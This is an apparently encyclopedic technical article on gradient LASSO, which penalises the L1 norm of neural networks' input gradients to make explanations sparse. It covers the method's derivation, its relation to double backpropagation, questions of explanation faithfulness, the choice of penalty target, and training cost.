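# Sparsity penalties on the input gradients of neural networks: gradient LASSO and its limits

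## Input gradients as explanations, and why sparsity was wanted

Gradient LASSO is a method for training neural networks so that each prediction appears to depend on only a few of the inputs. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez, computer scientists at Harvard University, proposed it in 2017 in a short paper, *The Neural LASSO*. The method adds a penalty to the error that training reduces. The penalty grows with the network's input gradient, a vector that records how fast the output changes as each input changes, and its form comes from LASSO, a statistical technique that sets small weights to zero. The aim is a network that predicts about as well as before, but whose individual predictions a person can explain by naming a handful of inputs. (Kim and Kim had already used the name "gradient LASSO" in 2004 for an algorithm that fits ordinary LASSO models, which is a different thing.)

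### Classifiers and their gradients

A classifier takes a vector x of D features, such as the entries in a row of a table or the pixels of an image, and returns a probability for each of K classes. A neural network first computes an unnormalised score for every class. These scores are the logits, z₁ to z_K. The softmax function then turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

ŷ_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

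Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower the cross-entropy between the true labels and the predictions, H(y, ŷ) = −Σ_k y_k log ŷ_k. Since y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, the sum equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. This loss is about 0.11 when the probability is 0.9, and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

Training differentiates the cross-entropy with respect to the parameters to lower it. The input gradient is the derivative of an output with respect to the input x, with the parameters held fixed. It has one number per feature at each example.

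Logistic regression with two features illustrates what the entries of an input gradient mean. Its log-odds, the difference between the logits of its two classes, are w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Their gradient with respect to x is the weight vector (w₁, w₂), which is the same for every x. If the weights are 2 and −0.5, raising the first feature by 0.1 raises the log-odds by 0.2.

Even here, it matters which output we differentiate. The gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the weight vector. At x = (1, 2) the log-odds are 1, p is 0.73, and the gradient is (0.39, −0.10). At x = (3, 2) the log-odds are 5, p is 0.993, and the gradient is (0.013, −0.003). The entries are in the same proportion but about thirty times smaller, even though the weights have not changed. The probability is already close to 1, so a small change to either feature hardly affects it.

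A neural network has no single weight per feature. If the log-odds were x₁ times x₂, for example, the gradient would be (x₂, x₁), which varies from point to point. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) uses this variation by taking the gradient of the predicted probability at an example x₀ as that example's "explanation vector". Near x₀, this vector acts like the weight vector of a linear model, because a small step changes the probability by roughly the dot product of the gradient and the step. The sign of each entry shows whether increasing that feature would raise or lower the probability, and the absolute value shows how strongly.

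Baehrens and colleagues demonstrated the method mainly on a drug discovery problem. They trained a Gaussian process classifier, a probabilistic model that is not a neural network, to predict whether a chemical compound causes mutations in DNA. They represented each compound by its counts of 142 molecular substructures, and used 2,000 compounds for training and 4,512 for testing. When they ranked the 142 features by average gradient, nine of the ten substructures already known to be toxic came near the top, and the five known to be detoxifying had an average rank of 138. The gradients for individual compounds also showed an exception that a single importance score, averaged over all compounds, would have hidden. Epoxides generally make a molecule mutagenic, and the gradient for epoxide was positive for almost all the compounds that contained one, except steroids, where it was slightly negative.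 Chemists had established in the 1980s that epoxides do not have this effect in steroids.

### LASSO, and why it produces zeros

An explanation vector for one of those compounds is still a list of 142 numbers, and explanations for text can be even longer. In the experiments of *The Neural LASSO*, an ordinary network classified newsgroup posts using 5,000 word features. On average, 4,167 of those features had gradients at least a tenth as large as the largest, which is too many for a person to read as an explanation.

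Statisticians had already addressed the same problem in linear models. In *Regression shrinkage and selection via the Lasso*, Tibshirani (1996) fitted these models by minimising the squared error while capping the L1 norm of the weights, which is the sum of their absolute values. The cap tends to make some weights exactly zero. Tibshirani presented the resulting models as interpretable because features with zero weight drop out of the formula.

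One weight is enough to see how this happens. Suppose that plain least squares would set the weight to z. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, the task becomes to choose β so as to minimise

½(β − z)² + λ|β|

and the solution is to move z towards zero by λ, stopping at zero if it gets there. Statisticians call this soft-thresholding. Now replace |β| with β², which gives an L2 penalty, known in statistics as ridge regression. The solution becomes z/(1 + 2λ). With λ = 1 the two compare as follows.

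| Weight without a penalty | Weight with the L1 penalty | Weight with the L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.27 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.1 |
| −2.5 | −1.5 | −0.83 |

The reason is that the L1 and L2 penalties grow at different rates near zero. If z = 0.8 and β moves from zero to a tiny amount ε, the squared error falls by about 0.8ε. The L1 penalty rises by ε, so the total increases and β stays at zero. The L2 penalty rises by only ε², which is much less than 0.8ε, so a small enough move always lowers the total and β never stays at zero.

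Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the same two formulas for models with many features, provided the features are orthogonal, and add that the ridge solution is never sparse. *Statistical Learning Theory* (Chen, 2025) reproduces a well-known picture of the two-weight case, in which the L1 cap confines the weights to a diamond and the L2 cap confines them to a disk. The diamond has corners on the axes, where one weight is zero, and the best permitted fit often lands on a corner. But soft-thresholding also biases the weights that remain nonzero, as slides from ETH Zurich point out, because it pulls even a large and well-supported weight towards zero by the same λ.

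In logistic regression, the weights are the gradient of the log-odds with respect to the inputs, so an L1 penalty on the weights is also an L1 penalty on an input gradient. In a nonlinear neural network, large weights do not always go with large derivatives, nor small weights with small ones, as Flake and Pearlmutter pointed out in *Differentiating Functions of the Jacobian with Respect to the Weights* (1999). Extending the LASSO to neural networks therefore requires choosing whether to penalise the weights or the gradients.

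Gradient LASSO penalises input gradients, where a zero applies to only one example, whereas a zero weight in ordinary LASSO removes the feature for every example. The network can therefore use lactate for one patient and age for the next. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez wanted a network that was sparse locally without being sparse globally.

### From double backpropagation to a preference for sparsity

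The idea of penalising input gradients is much older than the wish to explain anything with them. Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*, wanted networks that do better on unseen data, and reasoned that small changes to an input should not change the output. They added a term to the training objective to enforce this. In the notation of Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, the loss for one example is

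ℓ(f(x), y) + λ‖∇ₓℓ(f(x), y)‖₂²

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, such as the cross-entropy, and the second term is the squared length of its input gradient. The name refers to the computation. As *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) explains, one pass of differentiation yields the gradient with respect to the inputs, and another pass, through the result, yields the gradient of the penalty with respect to the parameters.

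This penalty is poorly suited to shortening explanations for two reasons. First, it squares the entries, which shrinks them all but doesn't particularly tend to make any of them zero. Second, it acts on the gradient of the loss, which is small wherever the network is already right. In the logistic example above, with a true label of 1, the penalty term (before multiplying by λ) is 0.31 where p is 0.73 and 0.0002 where p is 0.993. *L1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense* (2019) also objects that penalising the loss gradient does little where the classification is good.

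Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, turned the gradient penalty into a way of correcting a model's reasoning. Their worry was a classifier that scores well because of some accident in its data. The standard cautionary tale is a model of pneumonia patients that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk, because hospitals had given asthmatic patients better care. To prevent this, an expert fills in a table A with one row per training example and one column per feature, and enters a 1 wherever a feature ought to be irrelevant to that example. Training then minimises the cross-entropy plus

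λ₁ Σ_n Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σ_k log ŷ_nk)²

The loss also includes a small penalty on the parameters. If A is all zeros, this is ordinary training. If A is all ones, the loss discourages sensitivity to every input, much as double backpropagation does. If A is a mix of zeros and ones, the loss steers the network away from the inputs marked with ones.

They tested it on small networks with two hidden layers, using data to which they had added misleading cues. Decoy MNIST adds a 4×4 grey swatch to one corner of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the swatch encodes the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An ordinary network reached 99.6% accuracy in training but 55% in testing, compared with 96% in testing on the untouched digits. When the annotations marked the swatches as irrelevant, test accuracy returned to the level of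 the untouched data.

The table is the weak point of the method because it can take many annotations and, more seriously, someone has to know in advance which features are misleading. On a toy set of coloured images, switching the network from one rule to another took about a thousand annotated examples, 5% of the data, although 50 were enough if every training batch included annotated examples. To avoid having to know the misleading features in advance, Ross and colleagues suggested training a network, penalising the features with the largest gradients, then training again and repeating. This produces a set of models that rely on different features, but an expert still has to pick among them. Ross and colleagues also listed an L1 penalty, to encourage sparse gradients, among their ideas for further work.

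*The Neural LASSO* took up that idea later the same year. Filling A with ones and replacing the squares with absolute values turns the penalty above, up to a constant factor, into the one that Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez used, which is the L1 norm of the gradient of the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the prediction. This replaces the expert's table with a general preference for few inputs. Ross's master's thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* (2018), treats both projects as penalties on explanations that are "either inconsistent with domain knowledge or overly complex". The L1 penalty reduced the number of features with sizeable gradients on all six datasets in the 2017 paper, with little or no loss of predictive performance on five.

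Replacing the table with a sparsity penalty discards the knowledge of which inputs were wrong. On Decoy MNIST, nothing in an L1 penalty favours the digit over the swatch. If anything, it should favour the swatch, since a swatch covers 16 pixels and the strokes of a digit usually cover many more. Sparsity might, however, make it easier for a person to notice that the model relies on the swatch. Ross, Lage and Doshi-Velez give this as their motive, arguing that tests on held-out data cannot catch a bias that the training and test data share, so a domain expert has to be able to see it. But an expert who reads a short explanation will catch the bias only if the explanation is true of the model.

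### Short, plausible and faithful

People often confuse three properties of a good explanation. A short explanation lists few inputs. A plausible one makes sense to the person reading it. A faithful one correctly identifies which inputs the model's prediction depends on, even if the result makes little sense to the reader.

The experiments in *Right for the Right Reasons* include examples of each without the others. Ross and colleagues compared input gradients with LIME, a tool that perturbs an example many times and fits a sparse linear model to the resulting predictions. For a classifier of posts about atheism and Christianity, both methods linked "13" to Christianity and "edu" to atheism. No reader would find these links plausible, but the classifier probably relies on them, since two quite different methods found them.

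LIME also produced an explanation that was short and wrong. Ross and colleagues joined four measurements of iris flowers to a table of breast cancer data. Their network was using the flower measurements, because removing them from the test set lowered its accuracy from 92% to 81%. But LIME marked only one feature as important, and it came from the cancer data.

Ross and colleagues concluded that input gradients, by contrast, are "necessarily faithful to the model". This is true in a narrow sense, because the gradient is an exact property of the function that the network computes, with no sampling or fitting. But it describes only infinitesimal changes to the input, and a doctor who asks what a prediction depends on usually has larger changes in mind. Baehrens and colleagues had already described an example where the gradient misses a relevant feature. Three clusters of points lie in a horizontal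 row, with the middle cluster in one class and the outer two in another, so only the horizontal position matters. At the centre of the middle cluster, the probability of the middle class peaks, so its gradient is zero in every direction, and anyone who reads the gradient as a list of relevant features will conclude that there are none. Baehrens and colleagues suggested looking at second derivatives there, but conceded that this also fails where the probability is completely flat.

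Doubts of this kind have since led some researchers away from explaining finished models. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reviews networks whose architecture produces the explanation together with the prediction, and gives the poor faithfulness of after-the-fact methods as one reason for the interest in them. Gradient LASSO falls between explaining a finished model and building the explanation into the architecture. It changes how the model is trained, but nothing in the architecture restricts the prediction to the few inputs with large gradients.

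A network can depend on an input even if its derivative with respect to that input is near zero at every training example. Ignoring the input is the simplest way to get such derivatives, which is a reason for optimism, but the network can also be flat at the training examples and steep between them. Suppose an input records whether a word is absent (0) or present (1), and the network's log-odds are −4 at 0 and +4 at 1, level at both ends and steep in the middle. The derivative is zero at both values the input takes, so the penalty on it is also zero, yet the word alone moves the probability from 2% to 98%. The question about gradient LASSO is therefore whether training for a short explanation also gives a faithful one. The network may have stopped using the inputs whose derivatives the penalty shrank, or it may only have become flat at the points where the penalty is evaluated.

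## What is penalised: the gradient of the cross-entropy with a uniform guess

An L1 penalty could apply to the input gradients of a classifier's logits, its class probabilities, the logarithms of those probabilities, or its loss. Each choice would favour sparse explanations, but would penalise different examples most heavily. Ross and colleagues chose the cross-entropy between a uniform guess and the prediction, and this choice affects what the penalty can remove.

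### The loss

For an example x with label y, the loss in *The Neural LASSO* is

L = H(y, ŷ) + λ_θ‖θ‖₁ + λ_∇‖∇ₓH(1/K, ŷ)‖₁

and training minimises its average over each batch of examples. The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy with the true label. The second is the L1 norm of the network's parameters θ, which carries Tibshirani's penalty over to a network's weights. The third is gradient LASSO itself. In it, 1/K stands for the uniform guess, the prediction that gives each of the K classes the same probability.

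The constants λ_θ and λ_∇ set the strengths of the two penalties. Ross and colleagues wanted to compare the penalties, so their gradient-penalised networks had no L1 penalty on the weights.

The label y appears only in the first term. The gradient penalty depends only on the input and the network, so its value is the same whether the network classifies the example correctly or not.

### Certainty as distance from a uniform guess

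Written out, the uniform-guess cross-entropy is

H(1/K, ŷ) = −(1/K) Σ_k log ŷ_k

This is the average of the K losses that the network would incur if each class in turn were the correct one. Ross and colleagues interpret it as the model's level of certainty about its prediction. They do not give the algebra behind that reading, but it takes one line:

H(1/K, ŷ) = log K + Σ_k (1/K) log((1/K) / ŷ_k)

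The sum on the right is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the uniform guess to the prediction, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy is therefore lowest, at log K, when the network gives every class the same probability, and it rises with no upper limit as the prediction moves away from uniform. With two classes, the cross-entropy is 0.69 when the probabilities are equal, 1.20 when one of them is 0.9, and 2.31 when one of them is 0.99.

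With more classes, "certainty" describes this quantity only loosely. Every class counts equally in the average, so the smallest probabilities dominate it. Suppose a network with ten classes gives one class a probability of 0.91 and the others 0.01 each. Its uniform-guess cross-entropy is 4.2. If it instead splits its prediction evenly between two classes and gives each of the other eight a probability of one in a million, the cross-entropy rises to 11.2, even though the network now favours neither of the top two. The quantity measures how thoroughly the network has ruled classes out, which can differ from how sure it is of its first choice.

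Ross and colleagues describe their penalty in words as acting on the gradient of the sum of the log-probabilities, but their equation uses the cross-entropy H(1/K, ŷ). The sum equals −K times the cross-entropy. Taking the norm removes the minus sign but not the factor K, so a given λ is K times as strong when applied to the sum. With ten classes, a λ of 1 on the sum matches a λ of 10 on the cross-entropy. For a squared penalty, like the one in *Right for the Right Reasons*, the factor is K². Ross and colleagues avoided the problem by setting λ_∇ from the ratio of the two loss terms at the start of training.

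### The gradient in terms of the logits

The 2017 paper does not expand the gradient of H(1/K, ŷ), but the definition of the softmax is enough to do so. Write p_k for the probability ŷ_k. Its logarithm is z_k − log Σ_j exp(z_j), and differentiating with respect to the input gives

∇ log p_k = ∇z_k − Σ_j p_j ∇z_j

Averaging this over the K classes and reversing the sign gives

∇ₓH(1/K, ŷ) = Σ_k (p_k − 1/K) ∇z_k

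The penalised vector is thus a weighted sum of the logit gradients. Each class's weight is its probability minus 1/K, so the weights add up to zero. With four classes and probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the weights are 0.45, −0.15, −0.15 and −0.15. When the network gives one class a probability close to 1, the sum is close to the gradient of the difference between that class's logit and the average logit.

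With two classes, the weights are p − ½ and ½ − p, where p is the probability of the first class, so the sum is (p − ½) times the gradient of the log-odds. The gradients of other outputs are also multiples of the log-odds gradient. The table gives the size of the multiplier for four possible targets, where p is now the probability of the true class.

| Output whose gradient the penalty acts on | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
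|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-guess cross-entropy | 0 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| True-label loss | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Probability | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0099 |
| Log-odds | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All four rows multiply the same vector. At any one example, a two-class network's input gradient therefore has the same zeros and the same relative sizes of entries whichever output we differentiate, except at p = 0.5, where the first row is zero. The choice of target only changes how much each example contributes to the penalty. Four of the six datasets in *The Neural LASSO* have two classes.

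### Which predictions the penalty presses on

Unlike the penalty in double backpropagation, the uniform-guess penalty grows as the network becomes more confident. In the earlier logistic regression, with weights of 2 and −0.5, the L1 norm of the uniform-guess gradient is 0.58 where p is 0.73 and 1.23 where p is 0.993. For very confident predictions, the penalty is close to half the L1 norm of the log-odds gradient, and at p = 0.99 it is 98% of that value. Since most training examples end up with confident, correct predictions, this is a sensible choice for a method meant to give a short explanation for each of them.

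The penalty vanishes at the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, however many features the log-odds depend on. These borderline cases may be the ones that people most want explained. In a hospital, for example, someone might well ask why the network gives a patient even odds of survival, but the penalty does nothing there to reduce the number of features in the explanation.

This gap probably matters less in practice than in theory. Ross and colleagues built their networks from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The logits of such a network are linear within each of many regions of the input space, so the log-odds gradient is constant in each region. If a region contains both borderline and confident examples, the penalty at the confident ones makes that gradient sparser for all of them. In one of the paper's plots, on synthetic data in which two features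 decide the class, the gradients of the penalised network varied less with distance from the boundary than those of an ordinary network or one with a weight penalty. The plot covers only one region of one artificial dataset, but it shows no sign that the penalised network's gradients are sparse only where it is confident.

### Evidence for choosing this target

Ross and colleagues report that penalising this gradient "performs better" than penalising the gradients of probabilities or log-odds. They give no figures and do not say whether "better" refers to accuracy, sparsity or both. The probability penalty may perform worse because it shrinks to a fiftieth of the uniform-guess penalty at p = 0.99, as the table shows. The table offers no such explanation for the log-odds penalty, which weighs the log-odds gradient equally at every example, including those at the boundary.

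*Right for the Right Reasons* reports that log-probabilities worked best in practice, and that summing them over the classes gave slightly more stable results than using only the predicted class. Ross and colleagues suspected that discontinuities near the decision boundary explained the difference. The formulas support this for two classes. The gradient of the predicted class's log-probability jumps from half the log-odds gradient to minus half of it at the boundary, whereas the gradient of the sum passes smoothly through zero, so a penalty on it vanishes there.

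Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017) come closest to a measured comparison in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, where they call the uniform-guess penalty "certainty sensitivity". They squared the gradient entries rather than taking absolute values, and measured accuracy on photographs of house numbers altered slightly to fool the network. Penalising the gradient of the true-label loss gave slightly better accuracy than penalising the gradient of the uniform-guess cross-entropy, although it was sometimes more sensitive to the choice of λ. The uniform-guess penalty sometimes destabilised training. They did not measure sparsity, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the claim in *The Neural LASSO*, but the results show that the best target depends on the purpose.

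Ross and Doshi-Velez also tried penalising the input gradient of the network's entropy, H(ŷ, ŷ), a more common measure of uncertainty, and saw no effect. There are two possible reasons. For any fixed target distribution q, the gradient of the cross-entropy is Σ_k (p_k − q_k) ∇z_k. If the target is the network's own prediction, held fixed, then q equals p and the gradient is exactly zero. If the entropy is instead differentiated as a whole, the factor multiplying the logit gradient in the two-class case is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.20 at 0.9 and 0.05 at 0.99, so the penalty weakens as predictions approach certainty. Using a uniform guess as the target avoids both problems.

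### Why penalised networks are less certain

In preliminary experiments, Ross and colleagues noticed that their gradient-penalised networks made less certain predictions. They offered two explanations. First, the penalty directly limits how quickly certainty can change as the input changes. Second, the gradient of a log-probability is the gradient of the probability divided by the probability, and they expected this to become too large whenever any class has a very small probability.

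A calculation supports the first explanation. At the boundary of a two-class problem, the uniform-guess cross-entropy is 0.69. If one feature then changes by one unit, and the derivative with respect to that feature never exceeds 0.5 along the way, the cross-entropy can reach at most 1.19, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.9. A more confident prediction would require a steeper gradient or a longer distance. The penalty encourages such a limit on the derivative but does not guarantee it along the whole path, because it acts only at training examples.

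The second explanation is weaker than it looks, because the gradient of a small probability in a softmax network is proportional to that probability, so dividing by the probability does not make the ratio large. The formula for ∇ log p_k above contains no division. A log-probability has a large gradient only if the logits change steeply with the input, however small the probability is.

The weights p_k − 1/K suggest a third explanation, which *The Neural LASSO* does not give. A network can lower the penalty without dropping any features by shrinking all its logits. Suppose it assigns probability 0.99 to the correct one of two classes, and let a be the L1 norm of its log-odds gradient. The penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 0.49a. Halving the logits halves the gradient and lowers the probability to 0.91, so the penalty falls to 0.20a. The ordinary loss on the example rises only from 0.01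 to 0.10. Halving the logits therefore lowers the total loss whenever λa exceeds about 0.3.

Halving every logit doesn't change any example's predicted class or the order in which the network ranks examples by risk. Accuracy therefore stays the same, as does AUC, a measure of ranking that Ross and colleagues used for their two-class datasets. The number of features with sizeable gradients also stays the same, because it depends on ratios between the gradient entries. Only the probabilities change, moving towards the middle. A smaller penalty is therefore not by itself evidence of a shorter explanation, and a clinician who reads the output as a risk would see a different number despite the unchanged ranking. Ross and colleagues make a milder version of this last point, that more balanced probabilities may affect how people interpret the predictions.

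Lower certainty is not unique to the uniform-guess target. On handwritten digits, Ross and Doshi-Velez found that networks with a penalty on the true-label loss also gave higher probabilities to the classes they did not predict. Halving the logits raises that penalty for a confident correct prediction, from 0.01a to 0.05a in the example above, but lowers it for less confident predictions, from 0.27a to 0.19a at p = 0.73. The pressure towards lower certainty may therefore come mostly from uncertain examples or from the early part of training.

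On the sepsis data in *The Neural LASSO*, the penalised network predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. It was much less certain when it predicted survival than when it predicted death. The factor p − ½ has the same size on both sides of the boundary, so it cannot explain the difference. The network may need a steeper function of the laboratory values to identify survivors confidently, but the paper does not test this.

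### Cancellation with three or more classes

With two classes, the penalty can be zero only if the prediction is evenly split or the log-odds gradient is itself zero. With three, the logit gradients can also cancel one another. The simplest case looks much like the two-class boundary. Let the probabilities be close to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. Suppose that the first logit has gradient g, the second has gradient −g, and the third has gradient zero. The weighted sum is

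(½ − ⅓)g − (½ − ⅓)g − ⅓ · 0 = 0

so the penalty vanishes. Yet the log-odds between the first two classes have gradient 2g, and every feature with a nonzero entry in g influences the choice between them.

Cancellation can also happen when the prediction is confident. If the probabilities are close to 0.9, 0.1 and 0, the weights are 0.57, −0.23 and −0.33. Suppose one unit of a feature raises the first logit by 1 and the third by 1.7, and leaves the second unchanged. The contributions of the first and third logits cancel, so the feature adds nothing to the penalty. It still affects the prediction, since one more unit raises the probability of the first class from 0.90 to 0.96. The third class is so improbable that raising its logit has no visible effect on the output, but its weight in the penalty is still −0.33, as it is for any class with a probability near 0.

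This feature would appear in the gradient of the first class's probability, or of its log-odds against the second class. So with several classes, a sparse uniform-guess gradient does not guarantee that the gradients of the individual classes are sparse. Exact cancellation requires the logits to change in a particular ratio at each example, so it may be rare in trained networks. Measuring the gradient of each class separately would show whether it is.

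### Three meanings of "score function"

*The Neural LASSO* calls the penalised gradient the "score function" of the model with respect to its inputs, "a classic measure of sensitivity". "Score function" has at least three meanings, which are easy to confuse here.

In statistics, the score is the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a model's parameters. In work on generative models, it is the derivative of a log-density with respect to the data. Hyvärinen (2005) used the term this way in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*. He acknowledged that this was unconventional, noting that his function is strictly the score for a hypothetical parameter that shifts the whole distribution. This derivative suited his purpose because many models specify a density only up to an unknown constant, which disappears when the log-density is differentiated. In work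 on classifiers, the "score" of a class is often just its logit.

The gradient in gradient LASSO is closest to the statistical score, though it matches none of these meanings exactly. It is taken with respect to the input instead of the parameters, and it uses the sum of the log-probabilities of all K labels instead of the log-probability of the observed label. It is not the score of a density over inputs, because it differentiates the log-probabilities of labels.

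### Why individual logits are a poor target

The data-derivative meaning leads to a more serious objection to gradient explanations, which Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) raise in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but adds ∇g to every logit gradient. If g(x) is 100 times the first feature, for example, that feature will dominate every logit gradient in an ordinary network, although the predictions stay the same. The gradient of a single logit can therefore take any form and need not reflect how the classifier decides.

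Adding the same function g to every logit does not change the uniform-guess gradient. Each ∇z_k gains ∇g, so the weighted sum changes by ∇g times the total of the weights, which is zero. The other three targets in the table are also unaffected, because they too depend only on differences between logits. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggested penalising logit gradients as a possible variant of their method, but a network could then reduce the penalty on one class's logit to zero by subtracting that logit from all of them, with no effect on its predictions.

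Logit gradients often highlight sensible parts of an image, which is odd if they are so free to vary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they describe the data more than the decision. Each logit can be read as the logarithm of an unnormalised density over the images of its class, which makes its gradient a score function in Hyvärinen's sense. To test this, they trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes: an ordinary network, one with a loss term that brought its implied densities closer to the data, one with a term that did the reverse, and one with a penalty on the squared length of the logit gradient. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient marked as least relevant with the image's mean value and measured how much accuracy fell.

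The density-matched and gradient-penalised networks did best on this test, and the network with worsened densities did worst. More surprisingly, when Srinivas and Fleuret used all four sets of gradients to explain the ordinary network, the gradients of the density-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified its irrelevant pixels better than its own gradients did. Success on a deletion test therefore does not prove that an explanation is faithful to the model, since an explanation taken from a different model can pass by showing which pixels matter in the data.

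Srinivas and Fleuret's second argument, unlike their first, does apply to the uniform-guess gradient. Adding a small, rapid ripple to a function barely changes its values but can change its derivatives greatly. Suppose a network's log-odds rise linearly with a feature x, which is recorded to one decimal place. Replacing x with x − 0.016 sin(2πx/0.1) changes the log-odds by at most 0.016, and the probability by at most 0.004. But the derivative is now almost zero at every value x can take in the data, so the penalty on this feature nearly vanishes, as it did for the word in the earlier example.

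A small network cannot represent many such ripples, and there is no obvious reason for training to produce them. But strong penalties do seem to encourage flat spots of some kind. *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations* reports that when a squared gradient penalty far outweighed the cross-entropy on a toy problem with two features, the network's gradients fell to zero in some places, usually near the edges of the training data.

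## Training with the penalty and measuring the sparsity it gives

Gradient LASSO works with standard optimisers and software. Training shrinks the input gradient's entries but rarely makes them exactly zero, so measuring sparsity requires a threshold below which an entry counts as zero.

### One training step

A network with two inputs, one ReLU unit and two classes is enough to show the order of the computation. Its log-odds for the first class are 2 · max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂). Let w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.2, and let x = (1, 0) be an example from the first class.

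1. The forward pass computes the prediction. The ReLU unit outputs 1, the log-odds are 2 and the probability of the first class is 0.88, so the cross-entropy with the true label is 0.13.
2. The first backward pass computes the input gradient. The log-odds have gradient (2, 0.4), and multiplying by p − ½ gives the gradient of the uniform-guess cross-entropy, (0.76, 0.15).
3. The L1 norm of this gradient is 0.91. With λ_∇ = 0.1, it adds 0.09 to the loss.
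4. The second backward pass differentiates the total loss with respect to the parameters. For the two input weights, the cross-entropy contributes (−0.24, 0) and the weighted penalty contributes (0.13, 0.08), which makes (−0.11, 0.08).

The optimiser moves each weight in the opposite direction to its derivative, so w₁ rises and w₂ falls. The second input is zero here, so w₂ has no effect on the prediction, and the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to w₂ is zero. The penalty still lowers w₂, because the prediction would change if x₂ rose from zero.

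### Why this works in ReLU networks

The fourth step differentiates the input gradient with respect to the parameters, so it works in a ReLU network even though the second derivatives of the log-odds with respect to the inputs are zero almost everywhere. Those derivatives are zero because the log-odds are linear in the inputs within each region of the input space. In the example, the log-odds gradient is (2w₁, 2w₂), which is constant in x within the region but changes with the weights.

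Etmann shows that the same holds for deeper networks. Within a region, the input gradient of a logit varies linearly with the weights of any one layer and does not depend on the biases. The biases still affect the penalty because they change the probabilities and help determine where each ReLU unit switches on.

Switching makes the input gradient jump. If w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ fell below zero in the example, the log-odds gradient would drop at once from (2, 0.4) to (0, 0), and no derivative computed beforehand would reveal the drop. Etmann argues that this matters less in practice than in theory because training averages the penalty over a batch, which smooths the jumps. Ross and colleagues used batches of 128 on most of their datasets, so a jump at one example changes only one of the 128 terms in the average.

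The jumps also affect whether the penalty makes a network ignore an input or only flattens the network's response to it at the training examples. Switching off a unit at an example can flatten the network there, but the derivatives in step 4 only favor smaller slopes among the units that are already on. Training is therefore less likely to hide an input's influence by switching units off, though a unit can still switch off as a side effect of other changes.

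### What the extra passes cost

Steps 1 and 2 together resemble the forward pass of a network with twice as many layers, and step 4 backpropagates through all of them. Etmann measures the computation by counting how often training applies a layer's linear map (a matrix multiplication or a convolution) or its transpose, since these operations take most of the time. For a network with L layers, ordinary training needs 2L − 1 of them. Classical double backpropagation needs 4L − 1, because it penalises the gradient of the training loss and can reuse values that training already computes. Gradient LASSO penalises the gradient of a different quantity, so it needs 5L − 2. For the three-layer networks that Ross and colleagues used on tables and text, gradient LASSO needs 13 operations, compared with 5 for ordinary training. The ratio approaches 2.5 as networks get deeper.

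The penalty also increases memory use during training. At every layer, Etmann's formulas for the parameter gradients combine the activations from the forward pass with the corresponding values from the first backward pass. Training has to keep both until step 4, which roughly doubles the storage for intermediate values, although the parameters take up no more space.

*Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* measures training time with a penalty that uses a finite difference to avoid double backpropagation. The method takes the signs of the input gradient's entries as a direction, moves the input a short distance h in that direction and divides the change in the loss by h. The result is approximately proportional to the gradient's L1 norm, and ordinary backpropagation can differentiate it if the direction stays fixed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten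 classes, training took 2.06 hours without a penalty and about 5.2 hours with one. The finite difference was about 50% faster than exact double backpropagation on networks of this size, but only about 10% faster on smaller networks for handwritten digits.

Those experiments penalised the squared L1 norm of the gradient of the true-label loss. The same finite-difference shortcut should work for the uniform-guess cross-entropy. It might even improve on an exact derivative, because a finite difference is also affected by changes in slope within a distance h of the example.

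### Setting the strength of the penalty

Ross and colleagues chose a ratio of initial cross-entropy to initial gradient penalty for each dataset and set λ_∇ to produce it, according to the supplement to *The Neural LASSO*. The ratio was 1:2 on their synthetic data, 3:4 on the sepsis data, 1:10 on census incomes and both image datasets, and 1:100 on the newsgroup posts.

Suppose that, before training, the cross-entropy is 0.70 and the L1 norm of the gradient, averaged over examples, is 0.035. The supplement lists the cross-entropy first, so a ratio of 1:10 means that the weighted penalty starts at 7.0, ten times the cross-entropy. This requires λ_∇ = 7.0/0.035 = 200. If the penalty came first, it would start at 0.07, and λ_∇ would be 2. The supplement gives no worked example to confirm the first reading.

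The rule uses a ratio because the size of each term depends on details of the code and the data. If the code averages the gradient's absolute values over 50 features instead of summing them, the raw penalty in the example becomes 0.0007. Keeping λ_∇ at 200 would then make the penalty 50 times weaker, but the ratio rule raises λ_∇ to 10,000, which leaves training unchanged. Ross and colleagues report that the rule also made the trade-off more consistent across datasets and random restarts.

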